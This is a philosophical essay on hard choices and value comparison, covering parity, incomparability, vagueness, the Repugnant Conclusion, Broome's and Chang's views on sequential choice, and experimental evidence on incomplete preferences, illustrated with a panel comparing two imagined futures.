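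Nien-he Hsieh explains the same cases with values that are "clumpy". A teacher who gives only letter grades may give two very different essays a B, and correcting a comma in one will not raise its grade. If goodness as a future works like grades, A and B could be equally good and the extra year could still leave A+ no better than B. But A+ would then be no better than A either, unless we switch to a finer standard. And because this view treats A and B as equally good, it explains the cases without parity.

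### Commitment and drifting

Chang holds that a choice is justified only if the options are comparable. Because options on a par are comparable, a hard choice between them can still be justified. But the panel still needs to know what to do if A and B are on a par. Chang thinks the panel could toss a coin if A and B were equally good, but that this would be a mistake if they are on a par, because the difference between them is real.

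Chang proposes that when the reasons provided by the facts leave the options on a par, a person can commit to one of them. This commitment is an act of will that gives her a new reason to choose it. If Raz's undecided student commits to the clarinet, she gains a reason to practise every morning and to turn down the law firm. If she becomes a lawyer without committing to it, because the application form was shorter or her parents expected it, she has drifted. Drifting is not irrational, but Chang thinks that people who drift give up a chance to decide who they will be. Drifting one way and then the other can also leave a person worse off than when she started. Andersson and Herlitz make a similar point about Sartre's student, who can shape his own identity because moral codes do not settle his choice.

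The usual objection is that nobody can create reasons at will. If we could, a person could give herself a reason to count the bricks in a wall by deciding to have one. Chang replies that commitment works only when the other reasons leave the options on a par, so it cannot make a worse option the right choice. This answers the brick example, but it doesn't explain how an act of will can produce a reason even when the options are on a par. Promises are the closest parallel, since we give ourselves reasons by making them, but the person who receives a promise can hold us to it. Someone who commits to the clarinet on Monday can apparently cancel her commitment on Tuesday, which makes it hard to distinguish from a strong wish. A defender might say that love and friendship often give people reasons that began in something like a choice, but those reasons also depend on years of shared history,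 which a new commitment lacks.

Boot argues that parity is no improvement on Raz's incomparability on this point. Raz also thought that reason rules out the bad options and leaves the choice among the rest to the will. In both cases, Boot says, the choice is not completely justified, because the reasons for the chosen option do not outweigh those for the other. Chang can reply that they do outweigh them after a commitment. But if commitments create reasons, it is not obvious why a person could not commit to one of two incomparable options. Chang's claim that we can only plump for one of them needs more defence than the claim that they cannot be compared.

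Chang's theory also raises a problem for the panel, because a commitment gives a reason to the person who makes it. A reviewer who commits to B may have a reason to want a thousand-year life and to work for a world that offers one, but the rest of humanity has made no such commitment. A society could perhaps commit to one future through a long public debate, though many of the people who would live in that future could not take part.

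### Parfit's chain of populations

The hardest test for parity comes from comparing worlds with different numbers of people. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a world of ten billion people with excellent lives, and a much larger second world where lives are very slightly less good. The second world seems better, because the loss to each person is tiny and many more people have lives worth living. A third world, larger again and very slightly worse for each person, seems better still.

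Suppose the quality of life starts at 100, and each step lowers it by one point and triples the population. After 99 steps, the quality is 1, and there are about 1.7 × 10⁵⁷ people whose lives are barely worth living. If each world is better than the one before, and "better" is transitive, the last world is better than the first. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. A planning system that proposed these changes one at a time could reach the last world with a panel's approval at every step.

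To avoid the Repugnant Conclusion without giving up transitivity, we have to find a step in the chain that is not an improvement. Chang, in *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion*, proposes a zone somewhere in the middle of the chain where each world is on a par with the one before it. Transitivity then no longer implies that the last world is better than the first.

Toby Handfield showed that any solution of this type needs at least two breaks. Suppose the first world is better than the last, and the only break is between P and its successor Q, which are on a par, while every other step in the sequence is an improvement. Then P is either the first world or better than it, and the last world is either Q or better than Q. By transitivity, P is better than Q, so they are not on a par.

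Chang argues that P and Q are comparable, which would rule out incomparability as another way to break the series. She compares P with a world, P+, that has as many people as Q, all living as well as the people in P. P+ is better than P and therefore comparable with it. Q differs from P+ only by a slight loss in quality, and by the Difference Principle such a loss cannot produce incomparability, so Q is comparable with P too. This argument uses the principle only once, which makes it much less like a sorites than the chaining argument. But Chang's own solution includes a similar jump, because the same slight loss takes us from a world that is better than P to one that is only on a par with it.

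Parfit's own solution, published in 2016, was that comparisons between very different things are imprecise. We tend to picture goodness as an exact position on a line. If we give up that picture, two worlds can be "imprecisely equally good", and a small improvement in one need not make it better than the other. Parfit proposed that some world in the chain, say P, is better than any world beyond a certain zone, however many people that world contains. Within the zone, each world is imprecisely as good as its predecessor, so there is no sudden drop from P to the worlds beyond the zone.

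Chang doubts that the zone solves Parfit's problem. If imprecise equality is a form of equality, a sufficiently large improvement should turn it into betterness. We could then add people to each world in the zone until each was better than its predecessor. The zone would disappear, and some world would have to be better than the next one, however many people the next one contained. She also argues that the solution doesn't cover every chain. Suppose a thousand people have upper-class lives, and fifty steps each add one person and slightly lower everyone's quality of life, until 1,050 people have lower-class lives. Each step seems an improvement, yet the last world seems worse than the first. Parfit's solution depends on a claim like "the first world is better than any number of lower-class lives", but nobody needs to make that claim here.

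The main objection to parity is similar. Handfield and Rabinowicz argued in 2018 that if parity between P and Q breaks the chain of improvements, it must persist however many people we add to Q. Otherwise we could put the larger Q into the chain, and the improvements would continue. But it is difficult to believe that Q would not be better than P if P had a thousand people with excellent lives and Q had 10¹⁰⁰ people whose lives were just slightly less good.

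A large enough improvement usually ends parity. Two careers may be on a par, but if we keep raising the salary of one, it will eventually be better. Chang argues that parity survives such improvements only in special cases. She thinks values divide into "neighbourhoods", which are different ways for something to matter and need not form a ranking. Sixty-five years of excruciating torture and seventy years of slightly less intense torture both leave a person unable to lead a normal life. Chang thinks this "swamps" the pain added by the extra years, so neither experience is more painful and they remain on a par at any length. Vast numbers of people living at subsistence level could form a similar neighbourhood.

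This reply conflicts with Strong Pareto. Chang applies swamping to a billion people at subsistence and to the same world with 100,000 more people, and concludes that the two are on a par in social well-being. But the larger world has the same quality of life and more lives worth living, so by Strong Pareto it is better. Chang's argument against incomparability also needed P+ to be better than P for this reason. She could restrict swamping to some parts of the chain, but she would then need to explain why extra people with good lives improve a world in one part of the chain and make no difference to the comparison in another.

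Rabinowicz explains persistence with his permissible preferences. There may be reasonable views on which no number of extra people makes up for a loss of quality, and others on which a large number does, so however large Q gets, some permissible preferences will favour P and some will favour Q. Chang worries that if reason permits views this extreme, it will also permit odd preferences in easy cases, and many options that are clearly better will count as only on a par. That is a serious concern, although Rabinowicz could reply that a view may be reasonable about populations without being reasonable about, say, careers.

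Andersson and Garcia (2025), in *Persistent Value Relations*, also support parity that survives any increase. They describe "stubborn" forms of parity and equality, and explain them by what the compared things are like, without assuming that anything has infinite value or that extra units count for less and less. Andersson had earlier been sceptical of parity itself, arguing in *How It All Relates* (2017) that there is no reason to think things cannot be related as better, worse or equal.

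A reviewer can test whether parity between the two futures persists by imagining more and more people added to A, each with 120 healthy years, and asking whether A ever becomes better than B. If she thinks a hundred billion people would be enough, she has ordinary parity in mind and can tell the AI system roughly how large an improvement would settle the comparison. If she thinks no number of separate lives would ever make A better than a world with shared memories, she is committed to the kind of parity that is hardest to defend.

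## How to tell which kind a hard comparison is

A reviewer who asks how many extra people would make A better than B has assumed that the two futures are on a par. To check this, she needs tests that give different results under ignorance, vagueness, incomparability and parity. The small improvement test doesn't, because in all four cases she reports that the extra year has not settled the comparison. If she doesn't know how good B is, or if "flourishing" is vague, she can't say that A+ is better than B. If the futures are incomparable or on a par, A+ is not better than B. The objection in *The small improvement argument* concerned only vagueness and incomparability, but it also applies to ignorance and parity.

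Ignorance even weakens the test's one intended conclusion, that A and B are not equally good. Two futures could be exactly equal, and a reviewer who doesn't know this could still refuse to say that A+ beats B. So the test rules out equality only for someone who knows both options well.

Asking her why she hesitates is not enough to tell which kind of comparison she faces. She might say "I don't know whether A+ is better" or "A+ is not better", which are different answers. But Regan thinks that people often give the second when they are entitled only to the first, and we can't tell from her answer whether he is right.

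### Four tests

The table shows what each explanation predicts for four other tests. The last test covers only people who know all the relevant facts, because people with different guesses about the facts can reasonably disagree about almost anything.

| Test | Ignorance | Vagueness | Incomparability | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add facts | A ranking appears | No ranking | No ranking | No ranking |
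| Make the words precise by stipulation | No ranking until the facts are in | A ranking, which depends on the definition | A ranking only on the new definition; the old question is unaffected | The same as for incomparability |
| Make B worse by degrees | A overtakes B at one exact point, which the reviewer can't see | A is better on more and more sharpenings | No change up to the edge of a zone, then A is better | No change up to the edge of a zone, then A is better |
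| Can two fully informed people reasonably prefer opposite options? | No | Neither is definitely mistaken | No, if reason requires a preference gap | Yes |

We should expect more facts to produce a ranking only if the comparison is hard because of ignorance. If they don't produce one, that is weak evidence against ignorance until we have most of the relevant facts. Andersson and Herlitz mention the question of whether deafness or muteness reduces a person's health more. This comparison is still hard even though we can ask many people who live with each condition, so missing facts are unlikely to explain the difficulty. However, a reviewer who knows all the facts about A and B might still not know how much closeness matters, and epistemicists think some ignorance of this kind is permanent.

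For the second test, suppose the panel gives closeness a weight of 1.2. B then scores 136 points to A's 132. But if the panel doesn't know how close people in B would be, it can't fill in B's closeness score, and the new definition doesn't help. If A and B are incomparable or on a par, the panel has only ranked them by a consideration it has just invented. Chang's argument from resolutional remainder relies on this contrast with vagueness, which her critics reject. The test is more useful for finding out which word makes the comparison hard, because the panel can change one definition at a time and see whether the ranking changes.

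The third test is harder to carry out than the table suggests. Under ignorance, as in the earlier example where A is worth 50 and B is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100, making B ten points worse raises the chance that A is better from 50 to 60 percent. Under vagueness, shortening the lives in B from 1,000 to 950 years raises the weight below which A wins from 1 to 1.25. Under incomparability or parity, nothing changes until B reaches the edge of the zone. But a reviewer who doesn't know where the edge is will still become gradually more confident that B has passed it. Her confidence would rise smoothly in every case, so we can't use it to tell which explanation is correct.

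The last test distinguishes incomparability from parity only on an account like Rabinowicz's. If Raz is right about incomparable options, two reviewers could choose opposite futures without either making a mistake, whether the futures are incomparable or on a par, so the test wouldn't distinguish them.

### The tests applied to the two futures

If learning how few children B would have leads some members to rank A first, their hesitation was due to ignorance. Others may remain undecided, but the panel doesn't yet have all the facts about B.

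The second test gives a clearer result. A ranks ahead at every admissible weight if each memory-sharing group of five counts as one person, but the ranking still depends on the weight if each group counts as five. The vagueness of "person" is therefore part of what makes the comparison hard.

Making B worse shows how wide a reviewer's range of weights is. Suppose she is still undecided when people in B live for only 500 years. On the scoring used so far, B then has 50 points for life, so it beats A only if the weight on closeness is more than 3.5. If she hesitates because the weight is unsettled, her range must extend well beyond the 1.5 that the example allowed. She may also be thinking of something the scoring leaves out. The panel learns from this how much she cares about closeness, but not why she can't rank the futures.

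For the last test, a member who prefers A can probably see why a colleague prefers B. But she may find his preference reasonable only because neither of them knows what life in B would be like. She would have to judge whether it would still be reasonable if they both knew, which she can't do.

The hard comparison of A and B therefore involves some ignorance and some vagueness. It is still unclear whether the futures would also be incomparable or on a par once the panel had dealt with these.

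### How choices can reveal indecision

Economists have mostly studied the narrower question of whether people who can't decide are indifferent or have no preference at all. In *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, Eliaz and Ok (2006) argue that choices across more than one pair of options can show the difference, contrary to the traditional view that choices can't show it.

*Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice* (Ok and Tserenjigmid, 2022) gives an example that, applied to the three futures, supposes we can watch a reviewer choose many times. She picks each option half the time when offered A and B, or A+ and B, but she always picks A+ over A. This is the small improvement argument with choices in place of judgements. Her preference for A+ over A suggests that she isn't indifferent between B and either version of A, and it's more plausible that she can't compare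 them with B.

When all three futures are available, she picks A+ or B and never A, which violates a standard condition called the weak axiom of revealed preference. She sometimes picks A when B is available, so the axiom requires that whenever both are available and she is willing to pick B, she is also willing to pick A. Eliaz and Ok replace it with a weaker axiom, which lets her reject an option if she picks another from the menu and never picks the rejected option when that other one is available. She may reject A because she picks A+ and never picks A when A+ is available.

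The criterion needs care with real data. Ok and Tserenjigmid note that a person who picks one option 99 percent of the time probably prefers it and occasionally makes a mistake, though the choices alone also fit indifference. We also can't tell from the criterion why a person is indecisive, since a reviewer who lacks facts about B could make exactly the choices in the example.

### Experiments with people who cannot decide

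An indifferent person has no reason to pay for more time, because either option will do. Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, used this idea in a lottery experiment where subjects could postpone a choice at a small cost, and concluded that preferences are "significantly incomplete". Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, object that people might postpone for other reasons, such as expecting to learn more or wanting to keep their options open.

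*On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou 2021) reports a laboratory experiment that let people express indifference directly. The 138 subjects chose from 50 menus of gift cards and could pick several items from each menu. Of the 100 subjects whose choices came close to the standard model of rational choice, 83 percent were indifferent between at least two different items. An experimenter who doesn't allow for indifference could easily mistake it for something else. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (Gerasimou 2026) added a treatment in which subjects could also avoid or delay a choice at a small expected cost. The standard model best explained the choices of 33 percent of subjects, models of incomplete preferences best explained those of 22 percent, and none of the models fitted the remaining 45 percent well.

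Another approach lets people leave the choice to chance. In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2019) offered bets on the colour of a ball from an urn whose contents were unknown. Subjects could choose the bet, choose a lottery with known odds, or randomise between them. Randomising may be a sign of indecision or a way to hedge, so the second experiment measured what people would pay to randomise. Someone who values the hedge should pay something for it, whereas someone who just can't rank the options need not. About half the subjects behaved as a model of incomplete preferences predicts, and this result held when the size of the prize changed.

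In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) asked 639 people online to compare gambles whose payoffs depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day, three days later, would be a verb. For each pair, people could prefer one gamble, rank the two exactly the same, or answer "I don't know". An algorithm used their answers to predict which of two other gambles they would prefer, and they could be paid according to the prediction. The algorithm ignored every "I don't know", so people had a reason to give that answer when a guess would make the prediction less accurate.

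In this experiment, 39 percent of subjects answered "I don't know" at least once, but they did so in only about 3 percent of comparisons. They didn't seem to be confusing this answer with indifference. When a gamble was paired with itself, 93 percent ranked the two the same and fewer than 1 percent said they didn't know. Subjects tended to report indifference between gambles with similar payoffs and to answer "I don't know" when the payoffs were further apart. This is what we would expect from the example of the futures, where A and B differ greatly and the extra year is small.

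Nielsen and Rigotti also ran something close to the first test in the table. They told about 300 new subjects the exact odds, and 37 percent still said "I don't know" at least once, so the missing odds were not the main reason for indecision in the original experiment. In another treatment they hid some of the payoffs. When subjects compared a gamble paying $14 or an unknown sum with one paying $14 or a different unknown sum, 36 percent said they didn't know, so ignorance clearly can cause this answer.

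When the same people had to pick a gamble in every pair, as raters of AI outputs often must, they reversed 14 percent of the strict preferences they had stated. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that some of these reversals reflect gaps in preference that people don't notice. On that reading, nearly everyone has gaps, because 95 percent of subjects reversed at least one preference. But simple mistakes would also produce reversals, so the 39 percent is a safer figure.

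### Ruling out every complete ranking

Halevy and colleagues point out that the algorithm cannot detect that a subject would rather randomise than have either gamble. Their own experiment avoids this problem. They had 218 students bet on which of two shapes was larger, with a prize of 30 Canadian dollars for a correct bet. The students could choose the left shape, choose the right one, or randomise. They also compared each bet with lotteries of known odds, and could report a range of odds within which a fair coin would choose between the bet and the lottery.

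Suppose a student reports a range of 45 to 55 percent for both bets. No complete ranking of the options fits her answers, even if she likes to hedge.

1. At odds of 55 percent, she lets a coin choose between the left bet and the lottery, although she could have had the lottery for certain. If her preferences are complete, she ranks this mixture at least as high as the lottery.
2. The same applies to the mixture of the right bet and the lottery.
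3. Someone who doesn't mind hedging will also rank an even combination of the two mixtures at least as high as the lottery.
4. One of the shapes is larger, so an even combination of the two bets wins exactly half the time. Combining the two mixtures therefore gives her the 55 percent lottery half the time and a 50 percent chance the other half, which is a 52.5 percent chance of winning.
5. So she ranks a 52.5 percent chance of the prize at least as high as a 55 percent chance of the same prize, which makes no sense.

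The likely mistake is in the first step. She chose the mixture without ranking it at least as high as the lottery, because she couldn't rank them. (The argument also assumes that she considers each choice separately.)

The students randomised between the two shapes in 63 percent of rounds. Indifference could explain 32 percent of those rounds and hedging another 38 percent. The other 30 percent fitted neither explanation, and Halevy and colleagues attribute them to incomplete preferences. They call this a lower bound, since people with incomplete preferences can also make choices that fit a complete ranking.

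In this experiment, the students also saw a pair of squares and a pair of rectangles with almost the same areas. They bet on the larger square 58 percent of the time and the larger rectangle 55 percent of the time. For the squares, half of them gave exactly even odds for both bets, as indifferent people would. For the rectangles, only 18 percent did so, and 54 percent gave a range for at least one bet. Comparing squares requires only one length, but comparing rectangles requires trading width against height, which seems to leave people undecided rather than indifferent.

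But one rectangle was larger, and the experimenters knew which. A ranking existed and the students couldn't see it, which is how Regan describes every hard comparison. Their behaviour still counts as incomplete preference, so evidence of incomplete preferences is compatible with pure ignorance.

The same problem arises when the odds are known but people are unsure what they want. Nielsen and Rigotti explain such cases with a model by Robert Aumann, in which a person has a range of ways to value the outcomes and prefers one option to another only if it does better on all of them. The weights on closeness are one such range. The model works the same way whether those weights are guesses about one correct weight, meanings of "flourishing" or reasonable preferences, so we can't tell from data that fit the model which explanation is right.

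These studies make a strong case that some people have no preference between two options and are not indifferent either. But the subjects compared gift cards and modest sums of money for themselves, not which option was better for humanity, and nobody knows how often people would be undecided when comparing whole worlds.

All four explanations assume transitivity. *Ever since Ellsberg*, a 2026 study of choice under uncertainty, found incompleteness and intransitivity together, whereas standard theories give up either completeness or transitivity but not both. Raleigh argued that the small improvement argument could count against transitivity just as well as completeness, and the 2026 result suggests that both may fail for some people. That would concern only their preferences, since "better" could still be transitive.

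### When the facts cannot all be added

Nielsen and Rigotti could state the missing odds in one sentence. Someone who can't decide between coffee and tea can taste both. Some of the facts about B will not exist until people have lived there for centuries, so the panel can't complete the first test. This makes the other tests harder to interpret, because ignorance could also explain why a reviewer's confidence changes gradually or why her colleague's opposite preference seems reasonable.

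Suppose a reviewer begins with a probability of 50 percent that her hesitation is due to ignorance alone. The other 50 percent covers vagueness, incomparability and parity. Of the 50 points for ignorance, she assigns 20 to ignorance that research could remove and 30 to ignorance of facts that only people living in B could learn. If years of research produce no ranking, the 20 points shrink towards zero. The 30 points stay, because she would expect research to fail if it could not uncover the relevant facts. The probability of ignorance can therefore never fall below 30/80, or 37.5 percent. With coffee and tea, almost all the relevant facts can be learned, so continued failure to find a ranking would bring the probability of this kind of ignorance close to zero.

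She can partly get around the problem by assuming the missing facts. In one version of B, people are glad to be alive at 900 and their friendships have lasted. In another, most of them are bored and lonely. If she ranks the first version above A and the second below A, she hesitated because she didn't know which version the plan would produce. If she can't rank even the first version against A, she is hesitating for some other reason.

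This method covers only the possibilities that somebody has thought of, and the reviewer has to understand them in words she learned in a world like A. Suppose a volunteer in a memory-sharing trial reports that she can no longer tell whose wedding she is remembering. The reviewer learns a new fact about B, which reduces her ignorance, but she also learns that "whose" has no clear application there, which gives her one more vague word to deal with.

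## Choosing between such options once, repeatedly and under risk

A panel that cannot rank plans A and B may still have to approve one of them. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), Sen calls this need to choose before judgment is complete "decisional inescapability".

Sen's rule for such cases depends on the difference between optimal and maximal options. An optimal option is at least as good as every available alternative, while a maximal option is one that no available alternative is better than. If every pair of options can be ranked, every maximal option is also optimal. If the panel can choose between A, A+ and B, A is not maximal, because A+ is better. A+ and B are both maximal, but neither is optimal, because neither is at least as good as the other. Sen's rule allows the panel to choose either. In *Reason and Justice*, he rejects the belief that we must find the best option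 to finish reasoning about a choice. On his view, the panel has finished reasoning once it has ruled out A.

A chooser who insisted on an optimal option would be like Buridan's ass, which, in the old story, starved between two equally good piles of hay. John Broome comments that the ass died because it wasn't rational enough. Rationality doesn't forbid an option just because we can't say that it is the best.

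### Best on at least one sharpening

If the comparison is hard because "better" is vague, a similar rule is to choose an option that is best on at least one sharpening. For A, A+ and B, this gives the same answer as Sen's rule, because A+ is best at some weights on closeness and B at others, while A is never best. The two rules can disagree when one option is a compromise between two others. Suppose Future C scores 109 points for life and 20 for closeness, between A and B on both.

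| Weight on closeness | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 125 | 115 | 119 |
| 1 | 130 | 130 | 129 |
| 1.5 | 135 | 145 | 139 |

C is maximal because neither A nor B is definitely better than it: C beats B in the top row and A in the bottom row. But at every weight, at least one of A and B is better than C. If the comparison is vague, it is therefore definitely true that the panel could do better than C, although it is indefinite which future would be better. That seems a good reason to reject C. If the futures are incomparable or on a par, this reason does not apply, because neither A nor B is better than C.

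A panel might still favor C if it thinks one weight is correct but does not know which one. At any weight in the range, C is at most 6 points behind the best option, while A and B can each be 10 points behind. This is a cautious reason to favor C, and it does not depend on whether C could be best.

The rule about sharpenings also needs a small change. Suppose a future ties with A at a weight of 0.5 and is worse than A at every other weight. The rule permits it because it is joint best on one sharpening, but there is no reason to choose it when A is available. We should therefore also reject any option if some alternative is at least as good on every sharpening and better on at least one.

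### Whether "not worse" is enough

Chang doubts "maximalism", the view that a choice is justified merely because no alternative is better. She accepts that it sounds right. We imagine the reasons for and against each option as a contest, and an option that hasn't lost seems fair to choose. Chang replies that incomparable options never competed against each other, so it means little that neither has lost.

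Chang also tries to explain why maximalism is so popular. No law covers how many times a day people brush their teeth, so any number is legally justified by default. But practical reason covers everything we do on purpose, so none of it can be justified by default. *Are Hard Choices Cases of Incomparability?* makes this objection to Raz in particular, and Chang (2016) questions the same view in *Comparativism*.

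The analogy with hairstyles is unconvincing for A and B. Chess provides no reasons for or against a haircut, but the panel has many reasons for each future, and those reasons exclude some options, such as A when A+ is available. Sen can say that the panel's reasons apply to the choice and have ruled out every option they can. Chang is right that this leaves little to say to a member who wanted B. The panel could tell him that he had lost nothing if the futures were equally good, but if they are incomparable, it can only tell him that B was not better. This doesn't change what the panel should do, since Chang also thinks that people facing incomparable options can only plump for one of them.

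### Two choices that end badly

Sen's rule works less well over a series of choices. Broome shows this with Sartre's student in his chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's edited volume. One day the student can either stay in France with his mother or travel to England by a fairly safe route, and he stays. By the next day that route has closed, and he leaves by a more dangerous one, though he could still have stayed. He did not choose a worse option on either day, but he ends up with a dangerous journey when he could have had a safer one.

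The panel could do the same with the two futures. On Monday it considers A and B and approves A. Overnight the plan for B runs into trouble, and the best version still available is B−, in which everyone lives one year less. On Tuesday the panel reconsiders and approves B− over A, though B− is worse than B, which it could have had on Monday. Sen's rule would have excluded B− if the panel had considered all three futures together. But the rule covers only the options available at the time, so it permits B− on Tuesday.

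Sometimes this switch is not puzzling. If the panel learned on Monday night that a trial of memory sharing had gone much better than expected, it had good reason to approve A before the news and B− after it. It lost the year because it chose before the results were in. The puzzle arises when the panel switches without having learned anything.

### Broome's proof

Broome thinks vagueness gives the best solution, because it implies that the panel has definitely done something wrong. He argues this by considering any one sharpening of "better".

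1. On this sharpening, either B is better than A, or A is at least as good as B.
2. If B is better than A, the panel was wrong to approve A on Monday.
3. If A is at least as good as B, then A is better than B−, because B is better than B−. So the panel was wrong to approve B− on Tuesday.
4. Either way, one of the choices was wrong. This holds on every sharpening, so it is definitely true.

On the scoring used so far, Monday's choice was wrong if the weight on closeness is above 1, and Tuesday's was wrong if it is below 1.005. So at least one choice was wrong whatever the weight, and both were wrong if it is between 1 and 1.005. But neither was definitely wrong, since each was right at some weights. Broome adds that permissibility comes in degrees, so one choice may be closer to being wrong than the other.

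The proof also works for ignorance. If there is an exact ranking that nobody knows, one of the two choices was a mistake, though each might have been reasonable given what the panel knew. The proof doesn't work if A is incomparable with, or on a par with, both versions of B. Then line 1 is false, because B is not better than A and A is not at least as good as B.

The weakness of Broome's solution is that knowing it would be wrong to make both choices doesn't tell the panel what to do on Tuesday morning, when it has approved A and has to decide about B−. Elson has argued that it does, because the panel ought not to approve A and then B−, and it can no longer change its approval of A, so it ought not to approve B−.

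Broome rejects this reasoning with a case where the comparisons are easy. Suppose people in B would live for 5,000 years and people in B− for 4,999, so that both are clearly better than A. The panel foolishly approves A on Monday. By Elson's argument, it should reject B− on Tuesday, but it should obviously accept B− and repair most of the damage. Broome concludes that a past choice between options that are hard to compare need not restrict the next one, and that someone who changes course can be choosing sensibly at the time. That is plausible, but it means his solution doesn't prevent the mistake it identifies.

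### Cycles and money pumps

Rabinowicz offers a different diagnosis, on which it can be permissible to prefer A to B and also permissible to prefer B− to A. But reason requires everyone to prefer B to B−, so a person who held both optional preferences would prefer A to B, B to B−, and B− to A. Rabinowicz holds that such cyclic preferences are never permissible. If the panel's choices express its preferences, then its preferences are at fault.

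The usual argument against cyclic preferences is the money pump. Suppose someone who has X prefers Y to X, Z to Y, and X to Z. She will swap X for Y, then Y for Z, and then pay a small sum to get X back. She again has X but less money, and a trader can repeat the process. Rabinowicz accepts this argument, and he and Johan Gustafsson have developed a version that is harder to avoid.

Broome objects that a money pump shows only that cycles can lead to a bad outcome of the kind we were trying to explain. It doesn't explain what the panel did wrong. Rabinowicz also argues, independently, that preferring A to B consists in favouring A more strongly than B. Strengths can't form a cycle, so on this view cyclic preferences are impossible. The panel must then have acted against its preferences, which would be an odd accident, or changed them overnight. Broome sees nothing generally irrational in changing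 a preference after thinking about it, and the ban on cycles doesn't rule out such a change.

A person with gaps in her preferences can end up worse off even if those preferences contain no cycle. Suppose she swaps B for A because she doesn't prefer B to A, then swaps A for B−, a worse version of B, because she doesn't prefer A to B−. Unlike the victim of the usual money pump, she isn't required by her preferences to accept either swap, so she can avoid the loss by following a policy, such as never taking an option worse than one she has turned down. *Why Not Subagents*, a LessWrong page about agents with incomplete preferences, discusses a policy of this type called the "Caprice Rule". An agent that follows it can keep its gaps but must take its earlier choices into account.

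The drawback is that the policy lets trivial differences in history affect what a panel may choose. Two panels could face the same choice between A and B−, but the one that turned down B on Monday would have to stay with A, while the one that was never offered B could take either. If the first panel chose A on Monday by tossing a coin, the coin in effect also settled Tuesday's choice.

### Intentions that persist

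Broome's earlier solution, from 2001, was that the panel does nothing wrong but usually avoids the loss anyway. When the student decides to stay with his mother, he forms an intention, and people's intentions tend to last until they carry them out. He will probably still intend to stay the next day and so turn down the dangerous route. Broome later added that it is irrational to abandon an intention without thinking about it.

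This protection is weak, as he admits. It does not apply to a student who lies awake reconsidering, and people are especially likely to reconsider hard choices. A panel has even less protection than a person, because new members do not inherit earlier members' intentions. It could adopt a rule against reopening decisions, but that would also prevent it from correcting mistakes.

Broome also considers adding commitment, in Chang's sense, to the story. If the student commits himself to his mother, he may make staying better than either journey, and then it would be wrong to leave on the second day. But this helps only if he has made a commitment strong enough to settle the matter. He could count all his commitments and still find the options hard to compare.

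### Normative leakage

Chang thinks we should stop looking for a mistake. In her example, someone chooses a job in interior design over one in investment banking, then accepts an offer of the same banking job without its year-end bonus. Each choice is rational, but together they leave this person with a worse job than they could have had. Chang calls this loss "normative leakage" and considers it rationally permissible. She objects that the vagueness account always finds an error somewhere, even if Broome can divide that error between the two choices.

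Chang imagines what a world without hard comparisons would be like. In her Easy World, one option is always at least as good as the other, and people can see at once which it is. Everyone would have a best career, a best person to marry and a best number of children. In her Challenging World there would also always be an answer, but people would have to work to discover it. In both worlds, people would only find out what they ought to do and never settle it for themselves. Chang thinks the purpose of hard choices is to give us the freedom to settle it, including the freedom to change direction and accept a loss.

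People who leave one career for another often lose something on the way, and we don't usually call them irrational. But the fact that Easy World would be disappointing is no evidence that we don't live in it or in Challenging World. People can also be free to change direction even if Chang's conclusion is false. Broome agrees that the student may reasonably leave on the second day, and denies only that both of the student's choices were faultless.

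Chang's permission to leak applies only while the options remain on a par, but they may remain so through many switches. Suppose each change of plan causes a delay that takes away one percent of people's years of life, whichever future the panel approves next. If A and B are on a par whenever their order depends on the weight on closeness, the panel could switch between them about sixty times before the comparison became easy. By then people in either future would have lost nearly half their years of life. Chang might say that the panel was drifting, but she doesn't count drifting as irrational, so on her view the panel could do enormous damage without making a rational mistake. That damage would fall on other people, whereas someone who wastes her own career in this way mainly harms herself.

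### Take the Sugar

Uncertain outcomes cause a separate problem. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, describes someone with no preference between two items, A and B. She prefers A+, which is A with a small bonus, to A, and likewise B+ to B, but has no preference between A+ and B, or between B+ and A. Hare calls this attitude "insensitive to mild sweetening" and says it can be a form of "tortured ambivalence". A fair coin decides which of two closed boxes contains A and which contains B, and then somebody adds the bonus, the sugar, to one of the boxes. Is she required to take the box with the sugar?

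For the futures, the boxes correspond to two plans with uncertain results. Plan P gives everyone an extra healthy year, so it leads to either A+ or B+.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plan P | A+ | B+ |
| Plan Q | B | A |

The simple argument for P is that it offers an even chance of A+ and B+, while Q offers the same odds of the worse prizes A and B. Expected-value reasoning also favours P on any sharpening. With a weight of 0.5 on closeness, P is ahead by 11 points if the coin lands heads and behind by 9.9 if it lands tails. With a weight of 1.5, it is behind by 9 on heads and ahead by 10.1 on tails. P's average advantage is 0.55 points at every weight.

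If the coin lands heads, P gives A+ and Q gives B, and the panel has no preference between them. If it lands tails, P gives B+ and Q gives A, and again the panel has no preference. The panel therefore already knows that it will not prefer P's outcome to Q's once it learns how the coin landed, so it is hard to see why it should prefer P now.

Hare thinks we should take the sugar. Miriam Schoenfield argued in 2014 that we don't have to. Her principle is that, where only value matters, we are not required to choose an option if we are certain that it won't bring about more value than the alternative. If A+ is on a par with B, and B+ with A, the panel can be certain that P won't turn out better than Q.

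The conflict between the two lines of thought is sharper than it first appears.

1. Let Q* be a plan that leads to A on heads and B on tails. It offers the same chances of the same futures as Q, so Q* and Q are equally good.
2. P leads to A+ on heads and B+ on tails. However the coin lands, P turns out better than Q*. So P is better than Q*.
3. By transitivity, P is better than Q.
4. But however the coin lands, P does not turn out better than Q. If a plan that cannot turn out better is not a better plan, P is not better than Q.

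Lines 3 and 4 contradict each other, so at least one of the assumptions must be false. Ryan Doody has argued that a decision theory that keeps a principle like the one in line 4 must abandon transitivity. His *Hard Choices Made Harder* (2022) also proves that several constraints that each seem plausible cannot all hold for people with preferences like Hare's. Doody uses "ambivalence" to mean a psychological state, not a belief about value, so his problem would arise for an ambivalent reviewer even if the futures had an exact ranking.

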